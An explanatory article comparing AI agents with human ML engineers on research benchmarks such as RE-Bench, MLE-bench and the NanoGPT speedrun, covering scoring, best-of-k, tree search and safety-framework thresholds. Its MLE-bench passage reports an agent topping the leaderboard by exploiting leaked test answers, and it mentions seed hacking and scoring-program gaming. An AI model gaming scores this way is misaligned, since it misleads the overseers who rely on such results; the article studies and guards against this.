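# AI agents and human research engineers compared on machine learning experiments

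## The machine learning research loop and the tests that sample it

Machine learning research engineers write, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI models. Since 2024, several groups have given the same work to AI agents and compared the results with those of human experts. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a terminal, a code editor and graphics processors (GPUs), while nobody directs its individual steps. The tasks include making a training program faster, replicating a published paper and answering an open research question.

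AI developers' safety policies first motivated these tests. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) note that these policies name automated AI research and development (R&D) as a capability to anticipate, but that few evaluations measured it and none was both highly realistic and directly comparable with human performance. Two OpenAI teams proposed their benchmarks, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) and *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), as measures for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Starace and colleagues warn that systems that can replicate research and then improve on it might speed up AI development beyond people's ability to assess the risks. In 2023 the best systems could finish only R&D tasks that take seconds; according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers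 an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they now finish tasks that take experts hours to days. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since announced it may soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

### One experiment from start to finish

The NanoGPT speedrun is a convenient example of this work. It is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 data-centre GPUs. The model has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the clock stops when its validation loss reaches 3.28. Validation loss measures prediction error on text that the model did not train on. It is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. At 3.28, the model typically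 gives the right token a probability of about 4% (e^−3.28). METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

Suppose an engineer suspects that the learning rate falls too low near the end of training. The learning rate, η, sets how far each update moves the parameters:

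new parameters = old parameters − η × (a direction computed from the slope of the loss)

Training programs usually shrink the learning rate, η, on a schedule, so that the model takes large steps early and smaller ones later. If η drops almost to zero, the last updates may barely change the model and so waste time. The hypothesis is that a higher minimum η will bring the model to a validation loss of 3.28 in fewer steps. Both people and agents try changes like this. In one speedrun record credited to Station, an agent system, the minimum learning rate was raised and the model was also trained on short sequences early on.

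The code change is a line or two. The next step is a training run, which is one execution of the program from start to final score. METR began its own agent experiments from a record time of 85.56 seconds. A run at that speed on eight GPUs uses about 0.19 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). It costs 66 cents at $3.49 per GPU-hour, the price in *Athanor* (2026), a report on agents that research post-training, the later training that adapts a finished model.

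During the run, the engineer watches the loss curve, which plots loss against training steps. An early spike or a flat line usually means something broke, and the engineer can kill the run. In this experiment, the old and new curves should nearly coincide until η reaches the new floor. A large gap before that point would suggest a bug. Suppose the curves match as expected, and the new run ends with a loss of 3.276, compared with 3.280 for the old run.

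That is very weak evidence, because even two runs of identical code end at slightly different losses when the random starting values and the order of the data differ. This variation is called seed noise, after the "seed", the number that starts a random-number generator. If the final losses of identical runs have standard deviation σ, the difference between the average of *n* old runs and the average of *n* new ones has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). An effect half the size of σ needs about 32 runs of each version to be two standard errors from zero. On the speedrun, those 64 runs take an hour and a half of training and cost about $42, which is affordable but far more than the 66 cents spent on the first encouraging result. Prime Intellect, an AI company that has run agents on the speedrun, describes a related track that fixes the model and data and allows changes only to the optimiser (the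 rule for updating parameters) and settings such as the learning rate. Results on that track must clear a statistical noise floor, to prevent "seed hacking", which means rerunning the same code until a lucky seed produces a good number.

The engineer may also need an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component to see how much of the result depends on it. Station's record combined two changes, so we can't tell from its time alone which one helped. Testing four versions would separate their effects: neither change, the floor alone, the short sequences alone, and both. With ten changes there are 1,024 combinations, and nobody runs them all, so someone has to pick the few that matter.

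The last step is to decide whether to scale the idea up or drop it, and most ideas are dropped. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes how three Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments before they found a change that took 0.6 seconds off the record. The change improved the loss slightly, which first let them shorten the training schedule by 30 steps and so reduce the time. Such a gain may not carry over to a large model. METR cautions that training 124 million parameters probably looks very different from training 100 billion. Some ideas do transfer. Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun, was used to train the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on compute to find out how a pretraining method performs at the frontier, as METR (2026) points out in its July note on the cost of human and agent optimisation.

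### Numbers and judgement

The middle steps of this loop are editing the code, running it, repeating the run with other seeds, and running an ablation once someone has chosen it. These steps produce numerical results, and on the speedrun each run gives a figure within minutes. In the other steps, the engineer has to use judgement to choose what to suspect and which comparison would settle it, interpret an ambiguous curve, and decide when to give up or whether a small gain justifies a large run.

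Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, call the two sides implementation and research taste. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, similarly separate tasks that a program can verify from open-ended research. They argue that an agent can improve a fixed metric by trial and error, but cannot in this way arrive at a good set of hypotheses or recognize that an approach has failed and the project should start over. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the same team grant that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, but find that they fail at open-ended research.

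Speedrun runs take minutes, but runs in other research can take much longer. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) documents a ten-week project in which queueing and training took up roughly 90% of the time, and the median substantive run lasted about 2.5 hours. Sixty-four runs of that length, one after another, would take 160 hours. The agents in *Athanor* spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs and 3.6% reasoning about results. When results take this long, a badly chosen experiment wastes far more time, so judgement matters even when the score is perfectly clear.

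### Putting an agent in the engineer's place

The simplest automated version of the loop is autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. As *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes it, an agent repeatedly edits a training script, evaluates the result, and keeps or discards the change.

The model works inside a scaffold (or harness), a program that feeds it results, gives it tools and decides when to retry or stop. Any result for an agent is therefore a result for the model and scaffold together. Chan and colleagues ran the same model in three scaffolds with a 24-hour limit. In two of them, MLAB and OpenHands, runs tended to end early, sometimes within minutes, even though the model was instructed to keep improving its score for the full time. The third, AIDE, kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out or the model had produced 500 candidate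 solutions.

The human baseline consists of the scores that people reach on the same task as the agents, with stated time, tools and compute. These conditions vary between studies. Participants in PaperBench could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. Both studies used the best human attempt on each task as the expert score, which is harder to beat than a typical expert's score. Chan and colleagues used the public leaderboards of old competitions, so they could compare agents with many people but had no control over how those people had worked. They note that the agents often had newer technology than the original contestants.

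### Four kinds of test

No test covers the whole loop at realistic scale. Each fixes some of the steps in advance and measures the others.

The commonest kind is to optimise a score. The agent receives a working but mediocre program, a metric and a budget, and a verifier scores whatever it hands in. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) uses 36 such tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours, and places each result between the starting program and an expert's solution. This gives a normalised score:

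(agent's result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

If the starting program trains in 100 seconds, the reference solution in 80 and the agent's in 85, the agent scores 0.75. The score depends heavily on the reference, since a weak reference raises every score. The seven environments of RE-Bench are tests of this kind, as are the eight tasks of TasteVal. In TasteVal, the model under test only proposes and interprets experiments, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, implements them.

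Leaderboard tests rank agents against people. MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests, and awards agents medals by Kaggle's thresholds. A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10% of a contest with at least 1,000 teams, but only in the top 40% of one with fewer than 250. The speedrun is also a leaderboard. One weakness METR lists in using it as evidence is that its record omits failed ideas, whether a person or an agent had them. *TraceML* (2026) captures some of this missing work by pairing the successive versions that people and agents wrote for the same competitions.

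In a replication test, the agent must rebuild an idea that is already known to be good. Agents in PaperBench had to reproduce the results of machine learning papers without the original code. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests replication on 19 speedrun records, with hints ranging from none to a miniature paper about the improvement. Replication leaves the agent little choice of hypothesis but still requires a long series of implementation steps, and one wrong detail can spoil the final number.

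All of these are contained tasks, with a fixed goal, a fixed budget and a score that can be computed at the end. An open question has no such score. Some developers have sent papers written by AI systems to conference reviewers, but reviewers disagree a lot, and a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Kirgis and colleagues instead ran shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished study and the study's authors review the agent's paper. This kind of test covers nearly the whole research loop, but it is slow and its result is an expert opinion. Tests of ideas alone, a separate category in *ResearchGym* (2026), are not a substitute, because the agent never has to run anything.

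### The main comparisons

METR observes in its July note that most AI R&D benchmarks report either no human baseline or only a baseline score at 8 or 40 hours. These are the main studies that compare agents with people, with or without a human baseline.

| Comparison | Year | Task | Humans | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench: Chan and colleagues, OpenAI | 2024 | 75 Kaggle competitions | Past entrants on the public leaderboards | Uncontrolled for people; 24 per attempt for agents |
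| RE-Bench: Wijk and colleagues, METR | 2024, in proceedings 2025 | 7 research engineering environments | 61 experts, 71 attempts | 8 per attempt |
| PaperBench: Starace and colleagues, OpenAI | 2025 | Replicating 20 papers | 8 people with or studying for machine learning PhDs; 3 attempts on each of 4 papers | Up to 48 tracked hours |
| NanoGPT expenditure study: METR | 2026 | Speeding up the training program from record 78 | Interviews with 2 prolific contributors | About 16 per 1% improvement, estimated |
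| Shadow evaluations: Kirgis and colleagues, Princeton and others | 2026 | The research questions of 2 unpublished papers | The papers' authors, who also graded the agents | Months for the authors; 6 days for agents |
| TasteVal: Jaffe and Sherburn, P-Zero Research | 2026 | 8 tasks in choosing and interpreting experiments | 24 experts, at least 2 per task | Up to 40 GPU-hours or 120 clock hours, after 4–16 hours of reading |

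The hours do not all measure the same thing. PaperBench's include nights when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended, and METR's figure is an estimate of labour based on contributors' recollections. In some tests, the gap between people and agents may also be very different for current agents. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists PaperBench among tests that researchers ran once, on models from 2024 and 2025, and found no later results for any of them.

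## RE-Bench: people and agents on the same seven tasks

METR built RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) so that people and agents would work on the same problems under similar conditions. Wijk and colleagues released it in November 2024 with seven problems, which they call environments. A skilled engineer can make progress on each one within a working day but is unlikely to run out of things to improve.

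| Environment | What the engineer or agent has to do | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its behaviour | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast GPU program for a prefix sum over a very long list of numbers | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose embedding table METR has scrambled | Prediction loss on web text |
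| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one | Quality of the chosen settings and accuracy of the predicted loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words, without using division or exponentials | Prediction loss on web text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into a chatbot | How often a judge model prefers its answers to those of comparison models |
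| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontests | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the Rust programming language | Share of unseen problems solved |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU. A prefix sum is a running total, so the list 2, 5, 1 becomes 2, 7, 8. The embedding table is the first stage of a language model and turns each token into a list of numbers. If its entries are in the wrong places, every later stage gets the wrong input, even though the rest of the model is intact.

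The ban on division and exponentials is harsher than it looks. Transformers, the standard design for language models, repeatedly turn a list of raw scores *x* into weights that add up to 1:

weight of item *i* = e^(*x*ᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^(*x*ⱼ) over all items *j*)

This formula needs both forbidden operations, so a solver can't copy the usual code and has to find a substitute that still trains well.

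In the Scaling Law Experiment, the solver must predict the best settings for a large run from trial runs that may each use at most a fiftieth of that run's compute. The solver also can't see the score, whereas in an environment like Optimize a Kernel, they can run the scoring program to check whether a change helped. Because the solver has to judge the prediction from the trial runs alone, this task probably tests research judgement more than the others do.

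### The experts and the agents

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. It recruited them from its staff's professional networks, applicants for its own research jobs, and graduate programmes in machine learning. Those from the professional networks either had more than five years of relevant experience or had recently worked at an organisation such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An "expert" score on RE-Bench is therefore an average over people with quite different levels of experience, from doctoral students to engineers from the leading developers.

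The experts and agents got the same starting files and the same hardware, up to six H100 GPUs depending on the environment. The experts worked on these machines much as they would on any remote server. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-preview in one of two scaffolds, AIDE or METR's own Modular.

### From seconds and losses to one scale

Seconds, losses and win rates can't be averaged directly, so METR normalises every result so that the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution, which METR prepared in advance, scores 1. Solutions better than the reference score above 1.

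In Optimize LLM Foundry, for example, the starting fine-tuning script takes 300 seconds, the human reference solution takes 94, and the model's version takes 47, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Calculated from the raw seconds, the model's score would be (300 − 47) ÷ (300 − 94), or about 1.23.

But METR uses the logarithm of the running time on its two speed tasks, and the same figures then give

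ln(300 ÷ 47) ÷ ln(300 ÷ 94) = 1.85 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 1.60

Because the score is logarithmic, every halving of the time adds the same amount, 0.60, whether from 300 seconds to 150 or from 94 to 47. If the score were linear in seconds, the first halving would add 0.73 and the second only 0.23, although the second is probably harder to achieve.

Google DeepMind describes the 47-second result as "double the human-normalised baseline score". The model's script is twice as fast as the reference, but that is different from a normalised score of 2. A score of 2 would require a running time of about 29 seconds on METR's logarithmic scale, and a negative running time on a linear scale.

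### The results of 2024

The experts scored above zero in 58 of their 71 attempts (82%) and matched or beat the reference solution in 17 (24%). In the 13 attempts that did not score above zero, people whom METR had picked for relevant skill worked for eight hours without making a measurable improvement.

Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on how much time each had. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents made most of their gains early, while the people kept improving. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and one agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts.

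The human figure at 32 hours is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, and the agents' figure is likewise the best of many shorter attempts. For the two-hour human figure, METR took the scores that the experts had reached by that point in their eight-hour attempts. This is a little unfair to the experts, who may well have spent the first two hours reading the code and planning a thorough rewrite, whereas with a two-hour deadline they would have made quick improvements first.

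The "four times" figure is also fragile, because a ratio of normalised scores depends on where METR put the zero. If an agent scored 0.4 and an expert 0.1 (invented figures), the agent's score would be four times the expert's. But if METR had provided a worse starting program, one that would score −0.5 on the present scale, the same two solutions would score 0.6 and 0.4, and the ratio would be only one and a half. This sort of rescaling wouldn't change which side scored higher or the finding that the experts caught up as the budget grew, so these are the parts of the 2024 result worth keeping.

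### Gemini models on RE-Bench

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview are now far behind the frontier, but Google DeepMind has kept using RE-Bench to test its newer models for dangerous capabilities. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists RE-Bench as the company's autonomy test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not cross its threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the method for the next generation. The company left out the GPT-2 chatbot and the Rust contest task, because both need internet access, and ran the other five in METR's Modular scaffold with minimal changes. The model got 16 two-hour attempts at each task, which adds up to the 32-hour budget. To see how much luck affected the scores, Google DeepMind ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16, and kept the best score in each. For the Scaling Law Experiment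 it used the average instead, because the agent can't see its scores on that task and so can't pick its best attempt.

Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of the five tasks and scored roughly twice as high on the other two, Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported averages over all the tasks of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model ran in Deep Think mode, which spends more computation on reasoning, so the gain of 0.23 may come partly from the mode. The 1.27 average doesn't seem to depend on the 47-second script alone. If Google DeepMind used the same five tasks and weighted them equally, and if the script counts as 1.60, the other four tasks still average about 1.19.

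An average of 1.27 means that the model, given 32 hours per task, typically ended up with something better than METR's reference solution. That is a much better result than most of the experts managed in eight hours. It is not clearly better than what people manage in 32. If each expert attempt has a 24% chance of reaching the reference, the best of four attempts will reach it with a probability of

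1 − 0.76⁴ ≈ 0.67

So people also usually score 1 or more when they get the same budget and can keep only their best attempt. The two-thirds figure is only a rough guide, because the real chance varies from task to task. The right comparison for the 1.27 would be the experts' average best-of-four score on the same five tasks, which Google DeepMind did not print next to it.

### Why 1.27 did not trigger an alert

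Google DeepMind's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. Two of them concern machine learning R&D. Under Google DeepMind's definitions for Gemini 3 Pro, a model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. The framework gives no special significance to a RE-Bench score of 1.

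Each critical level has a lower alert threshold that serves as a safety buffer. Google DeepMind tests models at intervals, and a model could become more capable between tests. The company therefore sets the threshold low enough that if a model stays under it, the company can assume no model it develops before the next test will reach the critical level. It found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was under the alert threshold for both R&D levels, but it didn't publish the threshold as a number. Outsiders can work out only that it is above 1.27, and well above 1.04, since Google DeepMind called Gemini 3 Pro's result "substantially below" it.

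It is reasonable to set the bar above 1, because five tasks of a few hours each, all with a score that a program can compute, are a small part of what a research team does. A model could do very well on them and still be unable to replace the team. The tests also limit time but not spending, while the automation level requires comparable costs. This could matter for Deep Think, because Google DeepMind found in the cybersecurity tests of the same model that Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode after accounting for the cost of running the model.

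An RE-Bench result is then reassuring only when the score is low. Google DeepMind argues that because the benchmark covers a narrow subset of researchers' work, a model is unlikely to speed up AI progress meaningfully so long as its performance there "remains low". That argument works well for a model that scores 0.3, but it is harder to apply to one that scores 1.27 and so beats the reference solution on average. The safety claim then rests less on the test and more on the company's judgement of how much research work the test leaves out. Outsiders had little information with which to check that judgement. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that Google had published only a quick summary of these safety tests and no details.

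Google DeepMind also looked at its own research work for Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model. The "holistic assessment" of R&D risks in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, though some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Another post by the same blogger, *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company's list of the capability levels it can't rule out for the unmitigated model. The list covers cyberattacks, biological weapons information, and the stealth and situational awareness a model would need to evade oversight, but not machine learning R&D. The assessment looks at how far Google DeepMind has automated its own R&D, which is closer to what the critical levels describe than a benchmark score is, but much harder for anyone outside the company to repeat.

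### How much the human baseline can bear

Every later RE-Bench score relies on those 71 attempts from 2024, about ten per task. Suppose that experts' scores on one task have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of ten attempts then has a standard error of about 0.16, and an agent would have to score about 0.3 above or below the experts for the difference to mean much. Averaging over all seven tasks reduces the error to about 0.06, so the overall comparison is much firmer than any claim about a single task. But this average only measures how experts do on these seven tasks, which are a very small sample of research engineering. Google DeepMind's five tasks are an even smaller sample.

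The 32-hour human figures are less reliable than the averages because they depend on the best performers. If ten people attempted a task, the best of them is in 40% of all possible groups of four. One unusually good engineer can therefore raise the human score on a task a lot, and the experts' lead would have been smaller if METR had happened not to recruit that person.

Another complaint is that the experts had never seen the code before. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same complaint about another of METR's measures, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Because people with little background in a project are slow at it, the essay concludes that their timings should be discounted substantially when used to show how capable a model is. On RE-Bench, if an expert needs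 three of the eight hours to get oriented, five are left for improving the program. A colleague who already knew the code would have all eight, or 60% more.

How much this matters depends on whom the agent would replace. METR's comparison is about right for a company that wants an outsider to do a small, self-contained job, because an agent that starts from an empty context is a newcomer too. The comparison is too favorable to the agent if the alternative is an engineer who has worked on the same training code for two years. RE-Bench's environments are small enough to learn in a morning, unlike a developer's real codebase, so the benchmark probably understates that engineer's advantage.

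The eight-hour limit biases the comparison in the same direction. The experts were still improving when METR stopped them, and the best of four one-day attempts by different people is a poor substitute for one person working for four days. The four people each read the same files from scratch and repeat one another's mistakes, whereas one person would start the second day with everything learned on the first. However, one person can get stuck on a bad idea for four days, while the best-of-four rule discards bad attempts. We can't tell from the data which effect is larger. Wijk and colleagues warn that real research projects run for months, in bigger codebases, with less clear goals and slower results.

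The human baseline has also become less fair to people over time. Google DeepMind took its human results from the original study, so it compared a model from late 2025 with engineers who had 2024 tools. Engineers with current coding assistants would very likely score higher, but nobody has published a new round of expert attempts using them.

Contamination may also affect the results, because METR put the environments, the experts' data and the agents' transcripts online 15 months before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. A model may have read about these tasks during training, or its developer may have trained it on close imitations of them. A script that finishes in 47 seconds would still be that fast, but the result would be weaker evidence that the model can speed up a script that nobody has written about. In its account of the RE-Bench method for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind mentions no check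 for contamination and no search for attempts that gamed the scoring program, although it did examine transcripts for unintended shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests of the same model.

These problems don't all favour the agents. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, and Google DeepMind ran Gemini 3 Pro in one that METR had designed for models from 2024. A scaffold built for the newer model might well have raised its score. The published numbers are therefore closer to a lower bound on what people and agents can do than to a measure of their best.

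## Repeated attempts and search: how they raise agent scores

The agents in RE-Bench used their longest time budgets for best-of-k, running k separate attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one. This raises an agent's score even if the agent doesn't improve. The gain depends on the number of attempts and how much their scores vary.

### What the best of k attempts gains

Suppose an attempt either passes or fails, and passes with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, so at least one passes with probability

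1 − (1 − *p*)^k

For a continuous score, the best of k attempts is below some value *x* only if every attempt is below *x*. If one attempt falls below *x* with probability F(*x*), the best does so with probability F(*x*)^k. With eight attempts, this equals one half where F(*x*) is about 0.917, so the best of eight is typically as good as a result that only one attempt in twelve reaches. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is

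μ + σ × *m*ₖ

where *m*ₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one pass, if *p* = 0.2 | *m*ₖ | Expected best score, if μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.03 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.42 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 0.90 |

Going from one attempt to eight adds 0.28 to the score, but the next eight attempts add only 0.07. Best-of-k also favours inconsistent agents. An agent with a mean score of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 does worse on average than the agent in the table, but its best score in eight attempts averages 0.87.

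The pass/fail formula overestimates how much repeated attempts raise the score on a whole benchmark, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent with a 20% pass rate might pass a fifth of the tasks every time and never pass the rest, so more attempts would not raise its score. Real agents fall between this extreme and the case where all tasks are equally difficult, so the only way to find out what eight attempts achieve is to run them.

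On RE-Bench, Google DeepMind's agents got 16 two-hour attempts, while the human figure for the same 32 hours is the best of four eight-hour attempts. Taking the best attempt therefore raised the agents' score more, by 1.77 standard deviations against 1.03 for people. In an invented example where both sides score 1.0 at 32 hours and their attempts have a standard deviation of 0.4, a single attempt would average 0.29 for the agent and 0.59 for the person, about twice as much. Comparing single attempts puts the agent at a disadvantage, because its attempt lasted only a quarter as long. But longer attempts would probably not have helped the agents of 2024 much, since they made most of their gains early, so splitting up their budget was sensible.

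### Tree search

Independent attempts can't build on one another. Tree search is a scaffold method that lets them do so, by keeping many candidate programs, picking promising ones and branching new versions from them. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe the scaffold of that name, which both METR and OpenAI used in their 2024 tests. On a task such as predicting taxi fares, it works like this:

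1. **Draft.** The model receives the task and a short preview of the data. It outlines a plan and writes a complete program. AIDE repeats this until it has a set number of different first drafts, perhaps a linear model, a set of decision trees and a neural network.
2. **Run and score.** AIDE runs each program, which trains on part of the data and measures its error on validation data that it held back. The program and its score become a node in the tree.
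3. **Select.** A fixed rule chooses the next node to work on. If a program has crashed and still has debugging attempts left, AIDE picks that one. Otherwise it usually picks the working program with the best score.
4. **Debug or improve.** For a crashed program, the model sees the error log and tries to repair the code. For a working one, it makes a single change, such as a different optimiser, so that any difference in score is attributable to that change.
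5. **Repeat.** The new program becomes a child of the old one, and AIDE returns to the second step. When time runs out, it hands in the program with the best validation score.

At each step, the model receives a summary of earlier ideas and their results instead of the full history, which keeps the prompt short. On 16 Kaggle contests with tabular data, AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat 51% of the human contestants on average, compared with 41% for an engineer who directed ChatGPT by hand. Its results ranged from beating 13% of contestants in one contest to 92% in another.

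AIDE's selection rule is greedy, so it can get stuck. If the decision trees start out ahead but have little room to improve, AIDE may never return to the neural network that would have overtaken them. Two common alternatives are Monte Carlo tree search, which spends some attempts on less explored branches, and evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs and can combine two of them. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested all three policies with different sets of operators, the prompts and procedures that turn one program into the next. The best combination raised the medal rate on the easier part of MLE-bench from 39.6% to 47.7%. The gain depended on matching the policy to the operators. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, reports that with simple fixed operators,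 the more advanced policies had no statistically significant advantage over the greedy one.

*FML-bench* (2026) offers a plausible reason. Across 18 research tasks, a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks where many different changes would help, while broader search tended to do better where few would. An agent that started with greedy search and broadened it when progress stalled beat the other six agents.

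Sharing results seems to matter more when an agent has a lot of compute. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared evolutionary search with best-of-k on 30 MLE-bench competitions, using eight workers with one GPU each. They measured percentile rank, the agent's simulated position on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place.

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
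| Best-of-k, 8 GPUs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Evolutionary search, 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Best-of-k scores barely improved after the first day. By the end of the third day, a run on one GPU in which each new program built on earlier ones had nearly caught up with repeated attempts from scratch on eight GPUs.

### MLE-bench and its human baseline

MLE-bench compares agents with humans indirectly, using the leaderboards of 75 past Kaggle competitions. A medal means that an agent's score would have ranked high among the contestants, who typically had weeks and could submit many versions. It doesn't show what they could do in 24 hours with the agent's hardware. The test data also differ. Kaggle doesn't publish most of its hidden test sets, so Chan and colleagues split each competition's public training data into new training and test sets, then compared the agent's score on the new test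 set with the old leaderboard.

In 2024, results depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-4o won a medal in 0.8% of attempts in the MLAB scaffold, 4.4% in OpenHands and 8.7% in AIDE. The best combination, o1-preview in AIDE, reached 16.9%, Chan and colleagues' headline figure. These are averages over single attempts, and the benchmark's instructions recommend at least three runs of every task because agents' results vary so much. But a single AIDE attempt can contain hundreds of candidate programs, and AIDE submits the one with the best validation score, so even its single-attempt medal rate includes a lot of selection.

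The top score on the official leaderboard was 77.8% as of February 2026, the date of its latest entries. It belongs to Disarray, an agent that uses four models. Its developers acknowledge that it exploits leaked test answers. In a competition to outline structures in kidney images, for example, the test folder contains files that make a nearly perfect score trivial. Among entries not flagged for this, the best score is 61.3%, shared by two evolutionary or tree-search systems, MLEvolve and PiEvolve. That is more than three and a half times the 2024 result, though the underlying models have improved along with the scaffolds.

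On MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easier competitions, *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a medal rate of 77.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.7% for GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Each competition is worth 4.5 percentage points, so GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 17 medals to 16. A much smaller model that Du and colleagues trained for this sort of work also averaged 72.7%. Kimi K3 beat the median human contestant in 21 of the 22 competitions. The Lite set now hardly separates strong models, and a few of its tasks never measured much, because the median contestant scored almost as well as the winner.

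### Picking winners from noise

All these methods keep whatever scores best, and a score can be high by luck. Suppose an agent tries 100 variants of a training program, none of which has any real effect, and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 1%. According to the table above, the best of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. So the winning variant will look about 2.5% better than the original, although it is no better.

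Usually some variants do help a little. If their true effects have standard deviation τ and the measurement noise has standard deviation ν, the expected share of the winner's apparent gain that is real is

τ² ÷ (τ² + ν²)

With τ = 0.5% and ν = 1%, the best of 100 variants will appear to gain 2.8%, of which only a fifth, or 0.56%, is real. Averaging 16 runs of every variant would cut ν to 0.25% and raise the real share to four fifths, but it would take 16 times as much compute. It takes much less compute to rerun only the ten best variants with new seeds and choose among them using only the new results.

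Testing the winner on data that played no part in the selection exposes the problem. In the first example, the winner beats the original by 2.5% on the validation data but does no better than the original on the test data. The larger the drop from validation to test, the more of the apparent gain was due to luck or overfitting, in which a program fits peculiarities of the validation data that don't recur elsewhere.

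Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Toledo and colleagues that agents' medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the agents had submitted the candidate with the best test score instead of the one with the best validation score. A better selection method could recover only part of this difference, because choosing by test score also favors candidates that got lucky on the test data.

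Earlier researchers had found that scores could get worse as a search went on, and had attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think the main cause was noisy evaluation. When their agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, the average percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. Some programs survived because of a lucky split. In other cases, a bug in the evaluation code produced a perfect score, and the search kept building on the faulty program.

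Hambardzumyan and colleagues then stopped the agents from scoring their own candidates. They fixed one split of the data for the whole run, hid the answers, and scored every candidate in a separate container. They used one tenth of the labelled data to guide the search and another tenth, which the search never used, to choose the final submission. The 71.8 and 76.0 in the table above come from this set-up. To test the overfitting explanation, they also chose the final submission with the same data that had guided the search. If the agents had overfitted those data, this should have given clearly worse results, but it made very little difference. The evidence for their explanation is good at these budgets, though they expect that overfitting could still become a problem with more compute.

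### How much scaffold a strong model still needs

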